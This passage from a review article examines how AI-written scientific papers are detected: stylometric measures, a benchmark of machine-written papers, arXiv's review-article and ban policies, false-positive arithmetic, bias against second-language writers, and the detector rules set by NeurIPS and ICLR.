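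| F | 9.0 | 8.9 | −0.1 |

The differences add up to −0.8, an average of −0.13 bits per pair. If authorship had no effect, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. Six pairs allow 2⁶, or 64, combinations of signs. The total is −1.0 if all six differences are negative, and −0.8 if just one is positive and that one is any of the three differences of 0.1. Four combinations therefore give −0.8 or lower, and by symmetry four give +0.8 or higher. A total at least this far from zero would arise by chance in 8 of 64 cases, or 12.5%.

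Machine-written surveys had lower entropy in five of the six pairs, but this is weak evidence. A researcher who had predicted lower entropy in advance could count only the four negative sign combinations out of 64 and report a probability of 6.25%. Because earlier studies disagree about the direction, it is safer to count the positive combinations too, which gives 12.5%. With 24 pairs showing the same pattern, the probability would fall below one in a thousand. With five pairs it could never fall below 2/32, or 6.25%, however large the differences, so this test cannot settle the question with only a handful of papers.

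A measure that differs significantly between groups still needs to be tested on new papers before it can be used to classify them. A study of surveys could hold back half of its pairs for this, as Mosteller and Wallace did with the *Federalist* papers, along with all the papers by one model and all those on one topic. If a cut-off chosen on GPT surveys fails on Gemini's, it reflects features specific to one company's models.

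### Repetition in papers that machines are known to have written

*Science or Slop* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) carries out part of this design. It pairs each of 390 AI-written papers with a human-written one, in most cases on the same research problem and with the same kind of contribution. Of the AI-written papers, 143 came from FARS, a system that takes a research idea, runs the experiments and writes the manuscript. The other 247 were submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research done mainly by AI.

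They define "scientific slop" as recurring breakdowns in how the reasoning connects across a paper, and measure it in six ways. Macro redundancy is the measure closest to the repetition that Lin and colleagues describe. A sentence counts as recycled if at least half of its words lie in eight-word sequences that appeared in an earlier section. The score is the share of recycled sentences among all sentences of at least eight words. It doesn't measure word entropy or sentence openers, so a paper with a rich vocabulary and no "Furthermore" could still score badly.

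The table compares Binoculars, the best ordinary text detector in the test, with three of the six measures and the score that combines all six. Pair accuracy is how often a method identifies the machine-written paper in a pair, where guessing gives 50%.

| Method | What it responds to | Pair accuracy | Machine papers caught when 5% of human papers are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro redundancy | Sentences copied from earlier sections | 72.3% | 46.7% |
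| Citation isolation | Cited works that the text does not relate to any other work | 79.3% | 44.4% |
| Cross-section references | Sections, tables and figures that no other section mentions | 90.5% | 64.8% |
| All six measures combined | Average of the scores | 85.9% | 27.2% |
| Binoculars | Predictable wording | 68.7% | 23.8% |

Machine-written papers contain more repetition across sections than the human-written papers paired with them, which supports the explanation based on repeated phrases. The size of the difference is unclear. Oh and colleagues report that the average redundancy score was 0.40 higher in the machine-written papers, but 0.40 below the human average after one method of revision. If the score is the share of recycled sentences, at least 40% of the sentences in accepted human papers would have to be recycled. That is hard to believe, so the scores may be on some adjusted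 scale.

Oh and colleagues found more isolated citations in machine-written papers than in human-written ones. A citation is isolated if the sentence describes one earlier work without comparing it to another or grouping it with one. A text made of such sentences reads like a list, and lists tend to use additive connectives, so citation isolation is relevant to the repeated openers, though they did not count the openers themselves.

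The paired papers differ in quality. Leading venues had accepted every human paper, while Agents4Science rejected 199 of its 247 submissions. The combined score also distinguished rejected from accepted papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, better than chance in every year from 2017 to 2025, including years before language models could write a paper. The measures must therefore partly detect poor writing, whether by a person or a model.

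The human-written set has weaknesses too. Oh and colleagues accepted a paper as human-written if its first arXiv version dated from 2024 or earlier, so the set may include papers from 2023 and 2024 that were edited with a model. They accepted later papers only if the detector Pangram classified no more than 5% of the text as AI-written. At least 142 of the 390 human papers are from this later group, so the set depends partly on a detector, and papers by people whose prose resembles a model's were more likely to be excluded.

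The collection contains almost no surveys, with none among the FARS papers and only six among the Agents4Science submissions. The benchmark shows that repetition between sections is a feature of machine-written research papers, but the claim about surveys has not yet been tested this way.

Ordinary revision can also hide this repetition. When Oh and colleagues told the coding assistant Claude Code only to improve the machine-written papers, three rounds of editing roughly halved the gap in redundancy between them and human-written papers. Another editing program, given a list of the repeated sentences, brought the redundancy score far below the human average and in one example deleted four citations along with the repetition.

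### arXiv's rules on review articles

ArXiv has also responded to suspect surveys, using peer review rather than style as its test. *Attention Authors* (2025), its October announcement, requires a journal or conference to have peer-reviewed and accepted any review article or position paper before its authors submit it to the computer-science section. An early version of 404 Media's report wrongly suggested that the change banned all computer-science papers still under review, which the outlet later corrected.

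According to The Decoder, arXiv's stated reason was a flood of such papers, which generative AI had made easy to produce. Many were little more than annotated bibliographies, and the volunteer moderators had no time to judge their quality, so arXiv now leaves that to peer reviewers. arXiv had never officially accepted review articles, but moderators had let them in at their discretion.

ArXiv published no figures with the decision, so Elazar and Antoniak tried to supply them. They used a language model to sort papers into reviews and other papers and then estimated how many in each group were generated. In computer science in 2025, Pangram flagged 43.3% of reviews and 23.3% of other papers, judging by titles and abstracts. Reviews were thus more likely to look machine-written, as arXiv had suggested. But there were only about 12,000 of them, against 141,000 other papers. By their estimate,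 4,783 reviews and 26,801 other papers were generated, so a rule about reviews misses most of the generated papers. (At 23.3%, the second number should be nearer 33,000, which would strengthen the point.)

The rule also affects some fields far more than others. Reviews make up 49% of the papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category and 2% of those in computer vision. In arXiv's defence, its moderators also see the submissions they reject, while Elazar and Antoniak had data only on posted papers. The rejected reviews may have been worse and more often machine-generated. A poor review may also take more of a moderator's time than a poor experiment, a difference that Elazar and Antoniak's counts don't measure.

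In May 2026, according to 404 Media, arXiv spelled out a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. The ban applies to more than reviews. The examples are invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to make further changes to a summary. A moderator can verify both, unlike a low entropy score.

Since 1 October, arXiv has also limited how often anyone can submit, in every subject. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI tools. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets. The limit is two papers a month, but the blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies to the person who submits,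 so co-authors can take turns. An author with one collaborator could still post four surveys in a month, which the study by Lin and colleagues would count as abnormal.

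## Errors in judging a single paper

A difference between the averages of human and generated texts is not enough for an editor to decide whether a particular paper was generated. Shan and colleagues found that generated texts averaged two standard deviations higher than human texts in TTR and one higher in word entropy. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a cut-off that flags 5% of human texts would catch 64% of generated texts by TTR and only 26% by word entropy. More data would make the averages more certain but would not reduce the overlap between the groups.

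On the same curves, low entropy looks like weak evidence of a machine author, though Lin and colleagues reported it as a sign in suspect surveys. Only about 0.4% of generated texts would have entropy as low as the lowest 5% of human texts, so entropy that low would be about 12 times as common among human texts. The averages come from texts far shorter than a survey, so the ratio may not hold for surveys.

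### What a flag is worth

The classifier that Shan and colleagues trained on 14 features does better than any single measure. With its cut-off set to wrongly flag 5% of human texts (its false positive rate), it catches 91.3% of generated ones. The share of flags that are right also depends on the base rate, the share of machine-written texts among all the texts an editor checks. If models wrote 100 of 1,000 papers, the classifier would flag 91 of those and 45 of the 900 human papers, so 67% of its flags would be right. If models wrote only 20 of the 1,000, it would flag 18 of those and 49 human papers, so 27% of its flags would be right.

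In general, if b is the base rate, f the false positive rate and t the share of machine texts that the detector catches, the share of flags that are right is

tb / (tb + f(1 − b)).

| What the classifier looks for | False positive rate | Share caught | Flags that are right, base rate one in ten | Flags that are right, base rate one in fifty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | 5% | 91.3% | 67% | 27% |
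| Generated text | 1% | 80.1% | 90% | 62% |
| Edited text | 5% | 33.8% | 43% | 12% |
| Edited text | 1% | 17.5% | 66% | 26% |

A stricter cut-off makes flags more trustworthy but misses more texts. It misses more than four in five of the texts that a model edited.

The 1% rate is an estimate. Shan and colleagues tested the classifier on 1,000 human texts, so the cut-off depends on about ten of them. If the true rate were 2%, the 62% in the table would fall to 45%.

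When machine texts are rare, reducing false positives helps more than catching more texts. EditLens, the neural network that Shan and colleagues used for comparison, caught 98.7% of generated texts at a 1% false positive rate. If one text in fifty is generated, that raises the share of correct flags only from 62% to 67%. A detector that caught just half of the generated texts but wrongly flagged one human text in 10,000 would be right 99% of the time. Such low false positive rates seem possible. *SnapJudge* flagged 0.008% of proofs and 0.003% of prose passages in arXiv papers from 2018, 2019 and 2021, compared with 17.6% of proofs from August 2026. But the low rates come from older papers, and people who have since picked up wording from models may trigger more false alarms.

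Base rates can differ widely even within one conference. NeurIPS (2026), a machine-learning conference, ran the detector Pangram on submissions to two of its tracks. Pangram classified every passage as AI-generated in 28.2% of the position papers but in only 2.1% of a sample from the evaluations and datasets track. If those were the true base rates, a flag from the 14-feature classifier at a 5% false positive rate would be correct 88% of the time for position papers and 28% of the time for the other track. At ICLR, 9% of 2026 submissions had more than 50% AI content, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025).

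Other evidence that a machine wrote a paper has the same effect as a higher base rate. A flag at the 5% setting multiplies the odds of machine authorship by 91.3/5, or about 18. If an editor already has good reason to think the odds are even, the flag raises the probability to 95%. This calculation is valid only if the flag and the editor's other evidence are independent. If the editor checked the paper because its prose seemed repetitive, and the detector responds to the same repetition, the flag adds little new information.

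### Second-language writers

Concern about false accusations grew after a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford. In that study, detectors misclassified over 61% of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated, according to Scholastica, which makes software for academic journals. Researchers have linked such errors to simpler grammar, more repetition and a less varied vocabulary. Some inexperienced and second-language writers also overuse certain connectives, so counting "Furthermore" could add to the bias against them.

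A comparison between native and non-native writers also mixes the effects of language, topic, genre and experience. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this by comparing each document with its professionally edited version. They used 135,389 documents by non-native writers that human editors at Wordvice, an editing company where Jeong works, had corrected between 2018 and 2025. About 53% of the jobs were academic editing and 38% were admissions documents, so the collection is not purely scientific writing.

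They ran 13 publicly available detectors on both versions. Nearly every flag on the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022 must be an error, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. The table gives the share of these documents that each of six detectors flagged.

| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 21.9% | 8.9% |
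| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| RoBERTa | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Average log-likelihood | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Some of the highest rates reflect the cut-offs more than the writing. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For the average log-likelihood, this flags any text with a perplexity below about 148 (if the logarithms are natural). Human text usually has a much lower perplexity, so the detector flagged almost everything. The low rate for Binoculars doesn't show that it is a good detector, because the collection contains no text known to be machine-written and a program that never flagged anything would have had an even lower rate. Park and colleagues warn that the absolute rates depend on the cut-offs. They also report different rates for the same period elsewhere in the study, including 88.3%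 for RADAR and 16.7% for MAGE before editing, without explaining the difference.

The changes after editing are more informative, because the author and content stayed the same and a person did the editing. MAGE flagged far fewer documents after editing, while Fast-DetectGPT flagged more. The changes were larger in documents that editors had revised more heavily. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the least edited fifth and by 0.21 in the most edited fifth. Detectors therefore respond partly to the polish of the English, though not all in the same direction. However, the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in score changes.

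The study has no native speakers for comparison, so it cannot show how much more often detectors flag non-native writers. Machine translation may also raise the risk of false flags. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 14 detectors that averaged 96% accuracy on human text but 76% on human text that software had translated into English.

### Flags on recent abstracts

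Commercial detectors have done better on older scientific abstracts. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, sampled 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero, with a cut-off of 0.5, flagged any of the 306 from 2013 to 2015, so their false positive rate on such abstracts is probably below 1%.

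Of the 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%, with large differences between fields. The table also shows how many abstracts Pangram flagged after the model Gemini 3 Flash had rewritten them.

| Field | Abstracts, 2023–2025 | Pangram, as published | GPTZero, as published | Pangram, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 95 | 2.1% | 1.1% | 73.7% |
| Computer science | 83 | 9.6% | 6.0% | 69.9% |
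| Political science | 79 | 24.1% | 15.2% | 86.1% |
| Theology | 79 | 26.6% | 15.2% | 92.4% |

We can't tell whether the flags on recent abstracts are errors, because nobody knows which authors used a model. Neither detector flagged any of the theology or political science abstracts from ten years earlier, so the usual style of those fields does not by itself trigger a flag. Many of the recent flags are therefore probably due to authors using a model or picking up wording from one.

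The gap between fields could mean that theologians use models more than chemists, or that model text is easier to detect in theology. Judging by the last column, detectors seem only about a quarter more sensitive in theology, while theology's rate for published abstracts is 13 times that of chemistry. Differences in sensitivity therefore seem to explain only a small part of the gap.

Karr and colleagues also found that abstracts scored higher if they had more words of ten or more letters or more words from the Academic Word List, a list of 570 word families common in scholarly writing (correlations of 0.30 to 0.35). Abstracts with more numbers and symbols scored slightly lower. These correlations pool published abstracts with model rewrites, so they may arise because models tend to use long, academic words. They do not show that a person who writes this way is more likely to trigger a false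 alarm.

Karr and colleagues conclude that detectors penalize honest authors who use a model for light editing. After a model rewrote the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the older ones and 80% of the recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. But the prompt asked the model to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something, which goes beyond correcting grammar. NeurIPS tested narrower requests on 100-word passages from ten papers published in 2022. Pangram flagged none of the passages that GPT-5.5 had only proofread or lightly copy-edited. With ten passages, that result is consistent with a true flag rate of up to about 26%, so the test does not prove that light editing is safe. The two studies suggest that the risk depends heavily on how much the model rewrites.

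### When the model, field or genre changes

A detector's error rates apply only to texts like those its developers tested. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained classifiers on 30 countable features, including TTR, word entropy and the number of discourse markers. They used two collections, PAN CLEF (essays, news and fiction) and COLING (a broader mix that includes scientific papers and peer reviews). They scored the classifiers by F1 (maximum 100), which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of generated texts caught. One classifier trained on PAN CLEF scored 96.9 on new texts from the same collection and 67.2 on COLING. The scores of three others fell from 95–98 to 74–77.

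A classifier can have a fairly high F1 and still have a very high false positive rate. The best classifier trained on COLING had an F1 of about 80 on 10,000 texts from that collection. It caught 6,141 of the 6,280 generated texts but also flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts, or 74%. Flagging every text would have given an F1 of 77, and the classifiers trained on PAN CLEF did no better than that on COLING.

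The features behind the errors had little to do with authorship. The COLING classifier relied most on the number of paragraphs. The human texts it wrongly flagged had a median of one paragraph, while those it correctly classified had a median of 17. Since most scientific abstracts are a single paragraph, such a classifier would be biased against them regardless of their wording.

The averages for vocabulary and discourse markers show why a rule learned from one collection can fail on another. The marker rates in the table are the average number of markers per text divided by the average text length. Ghostbuster is a third collection, which contains essays, news and creative writing and which Pudasaini and colleagues used only for testing.

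| Collection | TTR, human | TTR, generated | Word entropy, human | Word entropy, generated | Markers per 1,000 words, human | Markers per 1,000 words, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN CLEF | 0.555 | 0.590 | 5.05 | 5.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| COLING | 0.626 | 0.608 | 5.90 | 5.95 | 1.47 | 2.32 |
| Ghostbuster | 0.494 | 0.494 | 6.75 | 6.76 | 3.62 | 2.89 |

Generated text had a higher TTR than human text in PAN CLEF, a lower one in COLING and the same one in Ghostbuster. It had more discourse markers in COLING and fewer in the other two. Someone who learned from COLING that machines overuse discourse markers would mistake human texts for generated ones in Ghostbuster. The longest texts have the lowest entropy, which suggests that the calculation differed between collections, so the entropy values are comparable only within a row. The generated texts were shorter in all three collections,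 which affects both TTR and entropy.

New models cause similar problems, and which one is hardest to recognise depends on the detector's training data. The best classifier trained on PAN CLEF missed 23% of texts by GPT-5.2 but fewer than 1% of those by Gemini 3 Pro. The best one trained on COLING missed 3% of the GPT-5.2 texts and 18% of the Gemini texts. Averaging four classifiers trained on PAN CLEF raised the F1 on Ghostbuster to 94.6, from 64.0 for the best single one. But Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that even a very accurate detector's score should not count as proof of misconduct.

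In academic writing, detectors work much better when trained on the right kind of text. In *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 749,000 human and machine texts, mainly from arXiv, Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg. They made the machine texts by having five models polish the human ones, so these are closer to edited than to generated text. Two neural detectors that they trained on texts from the same field scored an F1 of at least 0.96 out of 1. Two others, used as released, scored between 0.28 and 0.79.

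They also tested detectors on new fields, but on the harder task of identifying which model wrote a text. A detector trained on the humanities scored 0.82 in its own field and 0.67 in science and engineering. This shows that models leave somewhat different traces in different fields, but not how much worse the detector would become at telling human from machine text.

Deliberate rewriting lowers detection much more than a change of field. After Karr and colleagues ran the model-written abstracts through a commercial service that rewrites text to avoid detection, Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of them. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten abstracts were still scientifically correct, so some may have been unusable. A low score is still poor evidence that a person wrote a paper. An author who openly uses a model to polish a draft may be more likely to be flagged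 than one who tries to hide a machine-written paper.

### Readable reasons or higher accuracy

Neural detectors catch more machine text than stylometric classifiers do, especially when a model has only edited the text. In the study by Shan and colleagues, EditLens caught 76.0% of the edited texts at a 1% false positive rate, while the classifier using 14 stylometric features caught 17.5%.

Stylometric features are better than EditLens at one task, telling model-edited text from model-generated text (an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.85). This matters for journals that allow models to edit text but not to generate it. An editor at such a journal might use EditLens to find papers that involved a model, then use the 14 features to estimate whether the model edited or generated the text.

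The other advantage of stylometric features is that people can check them. An editor can tell an author that the paper's TTR is unusually high for its length, or that "Furthermore" opens 12 of its 60 paragraphs. The author can recount, point out that the editor included the reference list, or show that their earlier papers have the same habit. Many neural detectors give only a score, which leaves an author nothing specific to dispute. But a feature that is easy to understand can still be misleading. For example, the number of paragraphs led the COLING classifier to flag most of the human texts.

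### How people recognise machine writing

People often judge by eye whether a machine wrote a text, and they tend to be confident. Morgenstern and colleagues surveyed 74 high-school and university students in Vermont, and over 90% said they could at least sometimes tell when a machine had written something. Controlled studies, however, have found that untrained readers usually do little better than chance.

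The students' reasons contradicted one another. Some thought machine writing was flowery, with long sentences, while others thought it was plain, with short ones. Some took grammatical mistakes as a sign of a machine, and others took their absence as one. One student described machine writing as having both extremely formal grammar and grammatical errors.

Morgenstern and colleagues also collected 11,882 cases between October 2024 and September 2026 in which Wikipedia editors had marked an article as AI-generated. The editors gave a reason in 6,046 of them. They often objected to promotional or overly enthusiastic language, while the students objected to neutral language without opinions. Morgenstern and colleagues attribute this difference to what each group expects, since an encyclopedia should be neutral and a friend should have opinions. Many complaints were about excess, such as text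 that was "overly formal" or "too detailed".

Repeated use of "Furthermore" may be an unreliable sign of machine-generated text. A reader may notice it because it breaks the advice to vary one's sentences, but careless human writers ignore that advice too. A reader from a field where authors rarely use connectives may also find an ordinary number of them suspicious.

The share of the Wikipedia editors' reasons that named a feature of the text fell from about 80% in December 2025 to under 20% in September 2026, while more and more editors simply linked to the noticeboard where volunteers discuss suspected AI text. Editors also added examples from their own work to a shared list of signs, which other editors then cited. A sign can become established this way without anyone testing it. Three editors placed 70% of the marks, so the figures partly reflect the habits of a few people, though the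 share of reasons that only linked elsewhere also rose among the other editors. Nobody checked how many of the marks were correct, so the study cannot show whether the editors were good at recognising machine text.

### Screening and accusation

The best argument for counting words and openers is that it takes little effort. A short script can compute TTR, entropy and runs of "Furthermore" for thousands of papers without sending anything to an outside company. Reviewers can use the results to choose which papers to read more closely. A survey that repeats itself is worth a closer look even if a person wrote it, and a false alarm at this stage wastes only some reading time.

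A false alarm does far more harm if it leads to an accusation, and authors face this risk with every paper they submit. If a detector has a 1% false positive rate and errors are independent, an author who submits 20 papers has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. Errors are probably not independent, because a detector that misreads one paper by an author may misread the next for the same reason. In that case fewer authors would have any false flags, but some would have many, which an editor could mistake for a pattern of misconduct.

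The signs also become less reliable as authors learn about them, as the decline of "delve" suggests. The authors easiest to catch are then those who do not know about the signs or have no reason to hide anything.

Readers examining a paper more closely should therefore look for evidence that does not depend on style. The clearest example is a reference to a paper that does not exist, because anyone can check it and authors must answer for it even if they did not use a model. Neither a made-up reference nor a leftover chatbot remark proves that a model wrote the rest of the paper, but both show that the authors did not check what they submitted. Drafts and version histories can show how a paper developed, and authors can explain their argument or data. This evidence can also clear an author, which a style score rarely can.

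### Rules on detector evidence

Conferences disagree about how much a detector score can justify. Citing the risk of false positives, ICLR used detectors for its 2026 conference only to choose which papers its area chairs, the researchers who oversee the reviews, should check. It said it would act only if they found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. arXiv applies a similar standard to its one-year ban.

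NeurIPS went further for its 2026 position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. It required people to write the papers and allowed models only for copy-editing and similar changes. The organisers split each paper into passages of about 100 words and scored it by the share that Pangram classified as AI-generated. They rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without a normal right of appeal and requested proof that another 123 had followed the rule.

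| Share of passages flagged | Other condition | Result | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | Rejection | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had another rejected paper, or several sole-authored papers with at least one above 80% | Rejection | 79 |
| At least 50% | Authors denied using AI or did not declare it | Rejection | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Authors had to provide evidence | 123 |

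Before relying on Pangram, the organisers tested it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness in computing, and none scored 50% or more. Its false positive rate is therefore probably below 2%, which would mean at most about 18 wrongly flagged papers among the 969 submissions, even if people had written all of them. That is far fewer than 178, so most of the rejected papers probably did contain a lot of model text. But the test on 2022 papers doesn't measure how Pangram scores papers by authors who have since picked up model-like wording, and the test of permitted editing used only ten passages.

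The rule for authors who denied using AI is the hardest to defend. It makes sense if the detector is right, because those authors broke the rules on AI use and hid it. But if the detector is wrong, the rule treats authors more harshly for being honest, because they faced rejection at 50%, while authors who admitted some use would normally have been safe below 80%.

Authors who had to provide evidence needed an online version history showing the paper before and after a model edited it, and an analysis showing that the model added no new substance. The organisers expect such records to become normal. They are better evidence than a score, but requiring them favours authors who happened to write in software that keeps old versions.

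Journals have less settled rules. *From Detection to Disclosure* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2025) reports a discussion held by the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an advisory body for journals. It says that in August 2025 there was still no uniform, formal guidance on suspected but undisclosed AI use, and it recommends handling such cases like other integrity concerns that lack proof.

Using a detector can also break a journal's own rules. Talbot (2025), in *Ethics Clinic*, reports a case presented by a member of COPE's council, in which a reviewer had uploaded an unpublished manuscript to an open AI checker. Editors writing for the EBHC Conference, a meeting on evidence-based health care, could not repeat a detector test that someone else had run on a letter to their journal, because the journal barred AI from peer review and editing to protect confidential manuscripts. They could still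 look up the letter's two authors, who had published close to 500 letters on a wide range of topics in five years and had no other visible academic work.
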